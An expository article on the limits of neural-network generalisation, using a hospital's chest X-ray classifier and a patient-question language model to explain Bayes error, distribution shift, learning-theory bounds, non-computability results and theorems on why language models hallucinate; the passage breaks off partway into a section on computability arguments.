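# Limits of generalisation in neural networks, and which uses can tolerate the errors

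## How neural networks generalise, and the decision about their errors

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Networks label photographs, transcribe speech, flag suspicious payments and write chatbot replies. Developers supply examples with the right answers, and a computer adjusts the parameters until the network's output mostly matches those answers, so nobody writes down the rule the network follows. The network is then used on cases that were not in the training data. Being right on such cases is called generalisation. Useful networks are right on most new cases but still make some errors.

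More data or a better network will remove some of the remaining errors, but others will stay whatever the developers do. The decision whether to let a network do a particular job depends on the errors that will remain when it starts work and on the job's error tolerance, meaning the rate and severity of errors at which the use is still worthwhile.

### A network that reads chest X-rays

In an invented example, a hospital group wants a network to look for collapsed lung (pneumothorax) on 100,000 chest X-rays a year. Five per cent of the images, or 5,000, show one. The network finds 90% of these, so it detects 4,500 and misses 500. It also raises a false alarm on 5% of the other 95,000 images, which adds up to 4,750 false alarms.

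That makes 5,250 errors, or 5.25% of all images. Labelling every X-ray "no collapse" would produce only 5,000 errors, but it would be worse because it would miss every patient who needs treatment. Missed collapses and false alarms therefore need to be counted separately, since the overall error rate can't show whether the network is fit for the job.

The 5% false-alarm rate is realistic, but the 90% detection rate is probably generous. *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis* reports that one tool, at its developer's own setting, found 76% of collapsed lungs in hospital inpatients and 80% in outpatients, with false alarms for roughly 5% of the outpatients who had no collapsed lung. The 80% is based on very few cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 45% to 100%. Collapsed lungs seem to be harder to detect on X-rays of patients lying on their backs. *Performance of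 an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* reports that the software found 61.0% of collapses on such X-rays, including 97.4% of large ones and 44.9% of small ones.

### Training error and expected error

The hospital's 90% and 5% are predictions about X-rays that nobody has taken yet. To see what could support them, start with training. Each training example is a pair, an image $x$ and its right answer $y$. A loss function $\ell$ sets the penalty for the network's answer $f(x)$; the simplest one charges 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The training error is the average penalty over the $n$ training examples:

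$$R_{\text{train}}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

Training lowers this average. The computer takes a small batch of examples, works out for each parameter whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss on that batch, moves every parameter a little in the helpful direction, and goes on to the next batch. It usually passes through the whole dataset many times. (The method needs a loss that changes smoothly, so developers train on a smooth stand-in for the 0-or-1 penalty and count plain errors afterwards.)

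The hospital cares about a different average. Suppose that some process produces X-rays and their right answers, and that a probability distribution $P$ describes it. This is the training distribution. The expected error is the average penalty over everything the process could produce, weighted by how likely each case is:

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big]$$

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes generalisation error as the error a model would make on an infinite stream of further examples from the same distribution $P$. Developers have to estimate it because nobody knows $P$ exactly.

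The training error is a bad estimate of the error on new data, since the computer chose the parameters to make the training error small. The textbook compares two students before an exam. One has memorised every past paper, and the other has a poor memory but is good at spotting patterns and gets about 90% right. The memoriser does better if the exam reuses old questions, but she may be unable to answer new ones. Networks both memorise and learn patterns. Rohlfs (2022), in *Generalization in neural networks*, tested twelve older image classifiers on a sample of their training pictures and on pictures outside the training set. All twelve did better on the training pictures, by 7.7 to 19.1 percentage points. AlexNet, the oldest, scored 73.2% on training pictures and 56.6% on the others, while the much stronger ResNeXt scored 95.5% and 79.3%.

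It isn't obvious that the gap should be this small. A large network can fit randomly assigned labels, so it has the capacity to memorise its training data without learning anything general. Older theory based its guarantees on limits to what a class of models could fit, and *Dive into Deep Learning* says that these guarantees, applied straightforwardly, do not explain why deep networks generalise. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that simple linear models can also fit noise perfectly and still predict well, and that decades-old frameworks explain this behaviour. Part of the explanation may lie in the data. According to *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), real datasets compress well (a short description can reproduce them), and networks, even language models with random parameters, favour patterns with short descriptions. If so, networks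 generalise because this bias happens to suit the data people give them. That is a good reason to expect success on similar data, but it doesn't provide an error rate for a particular hospital.

To estimate $R_P$, developers hold some examples back from training as a test set. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. Because the network is fixed before it is tested, its error on the test set is an ordinary sample average, and estimating $R_P$ is like estimating a vote share from a poll. With $n$ test cases the standard error is at most $\sqrt{0.25/n}$, so 10,000 cases give the error rate to within about one percentage point, with 95% confidence. This works only while nobody uses the test results to choose or adjust the network. A developer who tries twenty versions on the same test set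 and keeps the best has partly fitted the network to that test set.

Even an untouched test set estimates the error on $P$, and the hospital needs the error on its own future cases. Call their distribution $Q$. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the relation as

$$R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + \Delta_{P\to Q}(f)$$

where $\Delta$ is the price of the change of distribution. If $Q$ and $P$ are the same, $\Delta$ is zero and the test result carries over. If they differ, a larger test set from $P$ doesn't help. A million test images from the developer's own hospitals would fix $R_P$ to within a tenth of a percentage point and leave $\Delta$ as unknown as before.

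### When the cases in use differ from the training data

Any difference between $P$ and $Q$ is a distribution shift. Such shifts are common enough in medical imaging that Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) warn in *Causality matters in medical imaging* that test-set performance often fails to represent performance in the clinic. How a shift affects the network depends on which part of the distribution changes.

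Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs, $P(x)$, changes, while the right answer for each input, $P(y \mid x)$, stays the same. Suppose a network is trained on images from a hospital where 80% of patients are under 60. It misclassifies 2% of images from these patients and 10% of images from older patients, so its overall error rate at the hospital is 3.6%. At a clinic where 80% of patients are older, its overall error rate rises to 8.4%, even though its error rate within each age group is unchanged.

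Label shift is a change in the share of each answer, $P(y)$, while the inputs belonging to each answer look the same as before. If the hospital moves its network from an emergency department, where 5% of X-rays show a collapsed lung, to routine check-ups, where 1% do, the network may still find 90% of the collapses and raise false alarms on 5% of the other images. Out of 100,000 check-up X-rays, it would then find 900 collapses and raise 4,950 false alarms. The share of its alarms that are right would fall from about 49% to about 15%, so a radiologist who answers them would reasonably feel that the network had got worse.

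In concept shift, the right answer for the same input changes, so $P(y \mid x)$ changes. A hospital might decide that a thin rim of air no longer counts as a collapse worth flagging. Castro and colleagues give the example of health centres that follow different grading policies, or that have trainees label images while others use senior radiologists. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks concept shift as the hardest kind for any learning method. It is hard because the images can look exactly as they did before, so only fresh labels would reveal the change.

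When a network moves to a new setting, several things tend to change at once. Castro and colleagues imagine a prostate-cancer network trained on images of mostly younger men from a high-resolution research scanner, then used in clinics with ordinary scanners and older patients. The network may also have learned to treat image quality as a sign of cancer. That would be a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has no stable link to it. In practice, *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, a study of one system in two countries, found enough variation between centres to recommend that each one validate the system locally before routine use.

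### Four meanings of "this error cannot be removed"

Suppose a vendor tells the hospital that some of the 500 missed collapses are unavoidable. The vendor could mean at least four things, and the hospital should respond differently to each.

The input may lack the needed information. If two patients, one with a collapsed lung and one without, can produce the same image, no network can be right about both. The Bayes error is the error of the best possible predictor given only the input, so no network can do better. *Cause-and-effect approach to turbulence forecasting* (2025) derives a limit of this type for forecasts from incomplete measurements and points out that a more complex model cannot lower it. Chest X-rays leave a lot out. In *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography*, radiologists used CT scans to confirm 3,573 abnormalities of several kinds and then looked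 for them on the same patients' X-rays; they could see 1,981, or 55.4%. Software might detect some of the other 44.6% from traces that radiologists don't see, but the result suggests that some patients need a different scan.

The vendor may instead mean that more data would help but no finite amount would suffice. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) defines a learning method as Bayes-consistent if its error approaches the Bayes error as the number of examples grows. The error may never reach that limit, and the speed at which it approaches varies. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet and Hanneke, 2020) shows that for any given class of rules to be learned, the best achievable error falls at one of only three rates: exponential, linear, or arbitrarily slow. At a linear rate, if 10,000 examples leave two percentage points of removable error, 20,000 leave about one and 40,000 about half.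 The removable error never reaches zero, but a hospital that can tolerate half a point knows roughly how much data it would have to collect. If the rate is arbitrarily slow, nobody can estimate that amount in advance.

A third possibility is that no guarantee is possible without an assumption linking training to use. Zhao's proof is short. Suppose the training data contain no X-rays of infants and the hospital will send some. Imagine two worlds that agree on every adult image and disagree on every infant image, so that an image showing a collapse in one is normal in the other. The training data are identical in both worlds, so training produces the same network, and each answer it gives on an infant is wrong in one of them. In at least one world, it must therefore be wrong on at least half the infants. Nobody believes that both worlds are equally plausible, since anatomy doesn't change abruptly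 at a certain age. But preferring one means assuming that infant lungs look enough like adult lungs, and the hospital has to defend or test that assumption. The proof limits what anyone can promise in advance, but the network may still do perfectly well on infants.

The weakest claim is that some failing input exists, however rare. The best-known such results concern hallucinations, plausible false statements that a language model presents as fact. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some standard of correct answers every language model must hallucinate on infinitely many inputs. It also proves that with enough good training data, a suitable algorithm and some prior knowledge of how long the inputs are, the probability of meeting such an input can be made as small as one likes. The two results are compatible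 because infinitely many inputs can together have a very low probability. For example, there are infinitely many possible prompts longer than a million words, but people almost never send one.

These claims are easy to confuse. A proof that some input will make a network fail is no reason to think that missed collapses can't be cut from 500 to 50. An excellent test result also doesn't show that next year's patients will resemble the test set.

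The hospital first sorts the network's errors by cause and measures them on new X-rays from its own patients. It then sets tolerable rates of missed collapses and false alarms. Before release, it asks for evidence that the network meets them. It lets the network pass doubtful images to a radiologist, and arranges checks on the network's other answers to limit the harm from wrong ones. Once the network is in service, the hospital keeps monitoring it for failures.

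## Finding the errors that noise and limited data leave

Even if the hospital's future X-rays come from the same distribution $P$ as the training images, so that $\Delta$ is zero, the network will still make errors. The best possible rule would also make some of them (the Bayes error). Others arise because the training set was too small or the network can't represent a better rule.

### The Bayes error

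If 100 X-rays look exactly alike and 8 of them come from patients with a collapsed lung, a rule that uses only the image can't distinguish those 8 from the other 92. Labelling them all "no collapse" gives 8 errors, and labelling them all "collapse" gives 92. Choosing at random doesn't help, because labelling each image "collapse" with probability $p$ gives $8(1-p) + 92p = 8 + 84p$ errors on average, which is smallest when $p$ is zero. Any rule that uses only the image therefore makes at least 8 errors on average.

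For the general case, write $\eta(x)$ for the probability that a patient with image $x$ has a collapsed lung. The best rule answers "collapse" when $\eta(x)$ is above one half, and its error rate is the Bayes error:

$$R^* = \mathbb{E}\big[\min(\eta(x),\, 1-\eta(x))\big]$$

This limit applies to the total number of errors, and the hospital can still choose which errors to make. If it flags all 100 look-alike images, it misses no collapses and raises 92 false alarms. If it considers a missed collapse 20 times as bad as a false alarm, it should flag them all, since 8 misses would be as bad as 160 false alarms. With that weighting, it should flag any image for which $\eta(x)$ is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. So when a vendor calls some misses unavoidable, the hospital should ask how many false alarms catching them would cause.

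A second measurement can lower the Bayes error. Suppose another scan splits the 100 patients into a group of 10, of whom 7 have a collapse, and a group of 90, of whom 1 does. The best rule now predicts a collapse for everyone in the small group and no one in the large one, which makes 3 + 1 = 4 errors. Extra information never raises the Bayes error, because a rule can ignore it, but it lowers the error only if it changes the best answer for some patients. If each group had contained 4 collapses, "no collapse" would have remained the best answer in both, with 8 errors as before.

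Using a larger network doesn't change the Bayes error, but shrinking the X-rays before training can raise it by removing detail that distinguished some patients from others. Wrong reference labels can also look like noise. If radiologists mislabelled 1% of the test images, a perfect network would appear to be wrong on those images, and careful relabelling would remove these apparent errors.

Nobody knows $\eta(x)$, so developers can only estimate the Bayes error. Cortes, Jackel and Chiang tried this in the 1990s, in *Limits on Learning Machine Accuracy Imposed by Data Quality*. They used three weeks of error records from AT&T's long-distance channels to predict trouble in the coming week. Always answering "no trouble" was wrong on 33% of their 16,325 examples, and their best network was wrong on 29% of test examples. They also estimated the error each network would have with unlimited data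 by averaging its training and test errors. This estimate levelled off at 24% as the networks grew, and at 25% for a different learning method. They conjectured that the data imposed a limit of about 25%, and they could not install equipment to measure anything more.

The agreement between the two methods is decent evidence of a limit, but only for the inputs used. Those inputs were daily averages of records taken every 15 minutes, and the full records might have supported better predictions. The averaging method also fails for a modern network that fits its training data perfectly, because the network's training error is zero however noisy the data are.

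### Approximation error and estimation error

Suppose the hospital sets its network to make as few errors of any kind as possible, and it errs on 3.5% of X-rays. Suppose also that the Bayes error is 2%, and that the best rule this network could represent, with its parameters set perfectly, would err on 2.5%. The half point between 2% and 2.5% is the approximation error. The remaining point is the estimation error, which arises because the developers had to choose the parameters from a limited sample. If $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of rules the network can represent and $\hat f$ is the trained network, then

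$$R_P(\hat f) = R^* + \underbrace{\Big(\min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R_P(h) - R^*\Big)}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{\Big(R_P(\hat f) - \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R_P(h)\Big)}_{\text{estimation error}}$$

(Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, count the Bayes error as part of the approximation error. It is useful to keep the two apart here, because a different network can lower only one of them.)

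Learning theory gives upper bounds on the estimation error. Suppose training picks, from $M$ candidate rules, the one with the fewest errors on $n$ examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the training error of every candidate is within

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its expected error. The chosen rule's expected error is then at most $\varepsilon$ above its training error. Its training error is no higher than that of the best candidate, which is itself at most $\varepsilon$ above the best candidate's expected error. The estimation error is therefore at most $2\varepsilon$. With 100 million candidates, 20,000 examples and 99% confidence, that is 4.9 percentage points, and with 80,000 examples it is 2.4.

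A network can represent too many rules to count, so the bound uses a measure of capacity, $d$, in place of $\ln M$. For yes-or-no answers, $d$ is the largest number of inputs that the rules in $\mathcal{H}$ can label in every possible way. The upper bound is a constant times $\sqrt{d/n}$. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that a guarantee of this kind, valid for every distribution, exists exactly when the capacity is finite.

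A matching lower bound also holds. Suppose the X-rays fall into $d$ equally common groups of look-alikes, and in each group the share with a collapse is slightly above or slightly below one half. The developer has about $n/d$ examples of each group, so the observed share typically differs from the true share by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{d/n}$. If the true share is closer to one half than that, any learning method will often pick the wrong answer for the group. When the true share's distance from one half is near this size, the average estimation error is a fixed fraction of $\sqrt{d/n}$. So in the worst case, halving the estimation error takes four times as much data.

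The error falls faster if some rule in $\mathcal{H}$ is never wrong. The upper bound is then $(\ln M + \ln(1/\delta))/n$, or about 0.12 percentage points for the same 100 million candidates and 20,000 examples. Rare cases set the lower bound. A kind of image that makes up one X-ray in $n$ has about a 37% chance of being absent from $n$ training examples. If there are $d$ such kinds, and the network can only guess at the absent ones, its expected error is at least about $0.18\,d/n$. Similar arithmetic applies to rare facts in language models. Bousquet and Hanneke's three rates also assume a rule that is never wrong, but they apply to one fixed distribution as the data grow, whereas the lower bounds here allow a different worst distribution for each $n$.

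These formulas are poor estimates of a large network's actual error rate, because the network's capacity is usually so large compared with the data that the upper bound exceeds 100%. Sterkenburg and colleagues add that when a network fits every training label, noise alone prevents the gap between training and expected error from shrinking to zero. If the Bayes error is 2%, such a network has a training error of zero and an expected error of at least 2%, however much data it is trained on.

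A larger network does not always have a larger estimation error. The test error of AT&T's networks rose once they had more than five hidden units (the units between input and output). But in many modern experiments, test error rises until the network is just large enough to fit the training data perfectly, then falls again as the network grows further.

Developers can still estimate by experiment how much of the error comes from each source. Suppose the hospital's network errs on 4.5% of test images when trained on a quarter of the data and on 3.5% when trained on all of it. If the estimation error follows the square-root rate, using all the data halved it from 2 percentage points to 1, and unlimited data would bring the total down to 2.5%. Trying other networks may then show how much of that 2.5% is approximation error. If several very different designs all level off at the same error rate,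 the remaining error is more likely to be Bayes error, and the money is probably better spent on another scan than on more training images.

### No free lunch, and the reply

The bounds above depend on a limited set of rules. If any rule is allowed, the training data provide no information about the correct outputs for inputs they don't include. Wolpert proved a result of this kind in 1996, and a small case shows why it holds.

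If each X-ray is described by three yes-or-no features, there are eight possible inputs. The training data contain the right answers for five of them. The other three could have any combination of answers, so eight labellings fit the data perfectly. A given learner is trained on the same data whichever labelling is correct, so it gives the same answers for those three inputs. The table counts the errors of two learners, with 1 for "collapse" and 0 for "no collapse".

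| True answers for the three unseen inputs | Errors of a learner that answers 0, 0, 0 | Errors of a learner that answers 1, 0, 1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Any other learner also averages 1.5 errors, the same as guessing by coin flip. The answer for each unseen input is 1 in four of the eight labellings and 0 in the other four, so whatever the learner answers is wrong four times. The three inputs therefore give 12 errors across the eight labellings.

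The average gives every labelling equal weight, but almost all labellings of a large set of inputs are patternless, while the labels in real datasets compress well. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* concludes that the theorems should play no part in debates about which kind of model to build. One of its experiments trained an image network on tables of data about subjects such as ad clicks and airline delays, with each row turned into a small picture. The network predicted well even though the arrangement of the pixels meant nothing, which suggests that its bias towards simple rules is useful well beyond images.

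Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, tested whether networks generalise well because they are biased towards simple functions. They used seven yes-or-no features, which give 128 possible inputs, and trained on 64 of them. About $2 \times 10^{19}$ labellings fit those 64, and a learner that picked one at random did no better than chance on the rest. Trained networks did much better when the true labelling was simple. The researchers then weakened the bias by starting training from more widely spread parameter values. The networks still fit all 64 training examples but made many more errors on simple labellings. Both versions did badly on very complex labellings.

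The proposed explanation is that two effects cancel. Each extra bit of description doubles the number of possible labellings, but in an ordinary network with random parameters it also roughly halves the chance of getting any particular labelling. As a result, complex labellings don't collectively outweigh simple ones, as they would if the bias towards simple labellings were somewhat weaker.

This is good evidence about why networks succeed on simple problems, but it doesn't guarantee success on a new one. "Simple" depends on the language of description. For example, the curves $\sin(\alpha x)$ have a single parameter but infinite capacity. Sterkenburg and colleagues also point out that the classical guarantees depend on the capacity of the whole set of rules, so a small set of complicated rules gets the same guarantee as a small set of simple ones. They know of no theorem showing that a rule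 is likely to generalise because it is simple. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) also questions whether the bias Mingard and colleagues measured can stand in for a universal measure of simplicity, and argues that restrictive assumptions remain.

So the no-free-lunch theorem would support the vendor only in claiming that no guarantee is possible without an assumption about the problem. The hospital can check that assumption without settling the argument about simplicity. If the diagnosis were patternless, the network would do no better than guessing on an untouched test set. A good test result is evidence that the network's bias suits the problem, as long as new images come from $P$. The Bayes error is a firmer limit, since no assumption about the problem can lower it.

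### Good networks that no algorithm can compute

The upper bounds also assumed that training finds the rule with the lowest training error. Finding this rule can be hard even for tiny networks. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) recounts a 1992 proof by Blum and Rivest that it is NP-complete to decide whether a certain network with two hidden units can fit a given set of examples, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. The proof concerns the worst case, though, and in practice large networks routinely fit their training data almost perfectly.

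Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022), in *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks*, studied the recovery of an image from incomplete measurements, as in an MRI scanner. Many images fit such measurements, and a standard method picks the one that minimises some penalty. They proved that for any whole number $K$ of at least 3, there is a class of these problems for which accurate networks exist, but no algorithm can reliably train one that is correct to $K$ digits. Some algorithm can reach $K-1$ digits, but there is no upper limit on the training data it may need. A fixed number of examples is enough to reach $K-2$ digits, and that number can be as small as one likes.

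A toy problem shows how this can happen. The task is to find $x_1$ and $x_2$ such that $a_1x_1 + a_2x_2 = 1$ and $|x_1| + |x_2|$ is as small as possible, where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are both close to 1. The answer is close to $(1, 0)$ if $a_1$ is slightly larger and close to $(0, 1)$ if $a_2$ is. A computer reads only finitely many digits of each number, and if those digits agree, it has to answer without enough information to tell which number is larger. However many digits it reads, some unequal pairs will agree on all of them. *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* (Boche, Fojtik and colleagues, 2025) traces many such results to this pattern, in which nearly identical data have answers that stay far apart.

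The effect occurs in real training runs. Colbrook's *Stable and Accurate Neural Networks* reports on networks trained on 8,000 examples of problems designed to stop them from getting the first, third or sixth digit right. In the hardest case, the errors stayed between 0.26 and 0.30 even when the data became about a million times more precise.

This matters less for the hospital than it may seem, because the theorem concerns specially constructed problems and the blocked digit may be one that nobody needs. The same researchers also proved that under conditions typical of MRI, an algorithm can compute networks that are both accurate and stable, meaning that small changes in the measurements cause only small changes in the image. Boche and colleagues found that the barriers largely disappear when the data have finite precision. A digital X-ray has finitely many pixels and grey levels, so in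 principle a computer could store the right answer for every possible image. This removes the computing problem but not the learning problem, because nobody has those answers. Finite precision also isn't a complete solution, because no general algorithm can check whether the rounded problem faithfully represents the original. Boche and colleagues consider it unclear how far non-computability limits practical performance.

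*The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) proves that for many simple classification problems, training a network of fixed design produces one that is either inaccurate or unstable, even though accurate and stable networks exist. So a theorem that networks can represent almost any rule, if a vendor cites one, shows very little about the network it is selling. A hospital considering that network needs test results for it, including results on slightly altered images.

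## Judging whether a language model's false statements can be trained away

Suppose the vendor of the X-ray network also offers the hospital a language model that answers questions about patients. Like other language models, it sometimes hallucinates, and it might state a wrong date of birth as confidently as a right one. The vendor promises that further training will stop this, and the hospital wants to know whether it can.

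Several theorems bear on the promise that a model's false statements can be trained away. The hospital can use the ones that bound how often a model errs. Others show only that the model fails on some input, which may be very rare.

### How writing relates to judging

Developers first pretrain a language model by collecting a large amount of text and adjusting the model's parameters until it predicts each next word well. The pretrained model assigns a probability to every possible text and writes by drawing from those probabilities. Further training turns it into an assistant. Errors in the collected text cause some hallucinations, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that pretraining would cause others even if every training text were true.

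The proof can't cover every model, because some never make a false statement. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give two examples in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier version of the same work: a model that always writes "I don't know", and one that only copies training texts. Pretraining aims to match the whole distribution of text, and both models do this badly. The theorem therefore has to connect a model's errors with how well it matches that distribution.

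It does so by comparing writing with an easier task, judging whether a given text is valid. Divide the plausible texts into a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors. Training texts come from a distribution $p$ that gives errors no probability, and the model has its own distribution $\hat p$. Now set an exam. Draw half of its texts from $p$, and pick the other half at random from $E$. Any language model can sit this exam without extra training: label a text "valid" if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, and "error" otherwise. Let $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ (for "is it valid") be the share of exam texts that this rule mislabels, and let $\text{err}$ be the probability that the model writes an error. Then

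$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta, \qquad \delta = |\hat p(T) - p(T)|$$

where $T$ is the set of texts above the threshold.

The proof treats the texts above and below the threshold separately. Above it, the only mislabelled texts are errors. Each makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the exam, and the model writes it with probability above $1/|E|$, so the model's error rate from this region is at least twice the mislabelled share of the exam. Below the threshold, the mislabelled texts are the valid ones. Half the exam comes from $p$, so their share of the exam is half the probability that $p$ assigns to the texts below the threshold. The model assigns this region at least the probability that $p$ does, minus $\delta$. At most $|V|/|E|$ of the model's probability here can go to valid texts, since there are at most $|V|$ of them, each with probability at most $1/|E|$.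 The rest must go to errors, and adding the model's errors from the two regions gives the bound.

For example, suppose each training text gives the birthday of one of 1,000 patients, all equally likely, and the collection covers 800 of them. With 365 possible dates per patient, there are 1,000 valid statements and 364,000 errors. A sensible pretrained model gives 80% of its probability to the 800 birthdays in its training data and spreads the other 20% evenly over every date for the remaining 200 patients. Each of those guesses has a probability just below 1/364,000, so the rule labels them all as errors. The rule is wrong about the 200 true statements among them, which make up 10% of the exam. The model's error rate is therefore at least 19.7%, which is twice 10%, minus 0.3% for $|V|/|E|$ and zero for $\delta$. The actual rate is 19.95%, because one in 365 of the guesses about those 200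 patients is right.

The term $|V|/|E|$ is small when there are many more ways for a statement to be wrong than right. For true-or-false questions it is about 1, which makes the bound useless, and Kalai and colleagues prove a separate theorem for questions with few possible answers.

The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration. Calibration usually means that a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. Here it is a weaker condition on the probabilities the model gives to texts, so a calibrated model can still sound sure of everything it writes. Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small. If the model gave too much or too little total probability to the texts above the threshold, multiplying all their probabilities by one factor and rescaling would lower the training loss. The slope of the loss in that direction has size $\delta$, so $\delta$ is near zero once training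 has settled at a minimum, provided the network is flexible enough to make the adjustment. But a model that gave every plausible text the same probability would also have a $\delta$ of zero, and it would write mostly errors.

The bound links hallucination to misclassification, which has familiar causes. One is approximation error, which occurs when a model's design keeps it from fitting the correct pattern well. Trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicted each word from the two before it. After "completely out of", such a model can't tell whether the sentence began with "She" or "He", so it gets "her mind" or "his mind" wrong at least half the time when both openings are equally common. Some later models miscounted the letters in a word because they processed text in chunks called tokens, which are often whole words. A better design can remove errors like these, but it can't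 supply a person's birthday if no training text contains it.

### Missing mass and facts that appear once

In the example, the 200 absent patients account for 20% of the birthdays that will come up. This share is the missing mass, the probability that the next example from the distribution is one that the training data lack. Developers can't measure it directly, since they don't know what they failed to collect. They can estimate it by counting the facts that appear exactly once, a method known as the Good–Turing estimate:

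$$\text{estimated missing mass} = \frac{\text{number of facts that appear exactly once}}{\text{number of training examples}}$$

This works because any training example could equally well have arrived last. It would then have been new only if its fact appeared nowhere else in the data, so the share of examples whose fact appears once estimates the chance that the next example will be new, called the missing mass. A fact with probability $q$ contributes $q(1-q)^n$ to the expected missing mass after $n$ examples and $q(1-q)^{n-1}$ to the expected share of one-offs. Summed over all facts, the two differ by at most $1/n$. Using the margin of error in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), an estimate from a million examples is within about 0.6 percentage points of the true missing mass, with 99% confidence.

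The hospital's patients provide a check. If the collection has 1,610 texts, each about a patient chosen at random, then on average about 200 patients never appear and about 322 appear exactly once. The estimate is 322/1,610, or 20%, as it should be. (The denominator is the number of texts. About 32% of the patients appear once, and that figure would be the wrong one to use.)

For facts that follow no pattern, the one-off share sets a floor under the error rate. Kalai and colleagues assume that each question $c$ has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others, and that the training data contain only correct answers and abstentions such as "I don't know". Let $s$ be the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples $N$, and let $E_c$ be the set of wrong answers to question $c$. Then, whatever the training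 method, with at least 99% probability

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta$$

The proof uses the exam again. The answers to the missing questions were not in the training data, so, as in the no-free-lunch argument, the rule scores 50% on those questions on average, however it labels the possible answers. Its errors on them therefore average half the missing mass, and the factor of 2 in the first theorem doubles this to the whole missing mass.

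If the data contain a billion birthday examples and 20% of them are one-offs, the two middle terms come to about 1.1 percentage points. A calibrated pretrained model is then wrong on at least about 19% of birthdays, close to the 20% that Kalai and colleagues quote. The supplement describes a model that comes very close to this floor. It memorises every answer in the training data. For any other question, it abstains as often as the training texts do and otherwise picks an answer at random. It is perfectly calibrated, and its error rate exceeds $s$ by no more than a small sampling term.

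The errors concern people whose birthdays are absent from the training texts. A large network can memorise the facts that appear only once, and the number of these only indicates how common the absent birthdays are. The percentage also assumes that questions ask about people in the same proportions as the training texts mention them. The error rate will be higher for someone who asks mainly about obscure people and almost zero for someone who asks about Einstein.

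Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved the original version of this result for a model that writes without being asked a question and cannot abstain. They separate arbitrary facts, such as where someone ate a tuna sandwich last Tuesday, from systematic ones, such as 572 < 120,523, which follow from a rule. They find no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors about systematic facts, or about arbitrary facts that the data repeat. The titles of research articles should be among the repeated facts, because authors and publishers list them in many places. Yet language models have been notorious for inventing references. The theorem about one-off facts doesn't explain those inventions, so the likelier cause is a poor model, and a better model or a database of titles should remove most of them.

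Collecting more text may not help much with the arbitrary facts. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many kinds of data, a constant fraction of items appear exactly once, no matter how large the collection grows.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how the share of facts that appear only once in training affects the rate of false statements. They used very simple models that predict each item in a list from the one before, trained on samples of 10,000 film facts (actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year), and varied how often facts repeated. As the one-off share rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. It could stay below the one-off share without violating the bound because miscalibration also rose. The coefficients varied a good deal between models and datasets, so the experiment is better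 evidence of the direction of the effect than of the formula's ability to predict a rate.

### Statements that the training data do not contain

Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation* that bad calibration isn't enough for a model to escape the bound in Kalai and Vempala's setting, even though the bound subtracts miscalibration. They define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements absent from its training data. A model that hallucinates must innovate, because the training data contain no false statements.

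If the statements absent from a language model's training data far outnumber the true statements, most of the probability that the model gives to absent statements probably goes to false ones. Suppose that at most $K$ statements are true, that $U$ is the set of absent statements, and that the data give no reason to think any statement in $U$ more likely to be true than another. Then each statement in $U$ has at most a $K/|U|$ chance of being true, so on average at least a fraction $1 - K/|U|$ of the probability that the model gives to $U$ goes to false statements. With a million true statements and a billion absent ones, that fraction is at least 99.9%. The argument doesn't assume that the model is calibrated or that it was trained on a particular amount of data.

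The result depends heavily on the assumption that all statements absent from the training data are equally likely. A model that has learned addition gives probability to sums it was not trained on, and most of those sums are right. This kind of innovation is also generalisation, and it works because a pattern makes some absent statements more likely than others. Patients' birthdays have no such pattern, so a model that innovates about them will almost always be wrong. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on which statements are false may reduce hallucination even in a model that still innovates.

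### A function that defeats every model on a list

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) make an argument that doesn't use probabilities. They treat a language model as a computable function, meaning that a program can work out its answer to any question in finite time. They treat the truth as another function, $f$, which gives the one correct answer to each question. By their definition, a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it disagrees with $f$ on at least one question.

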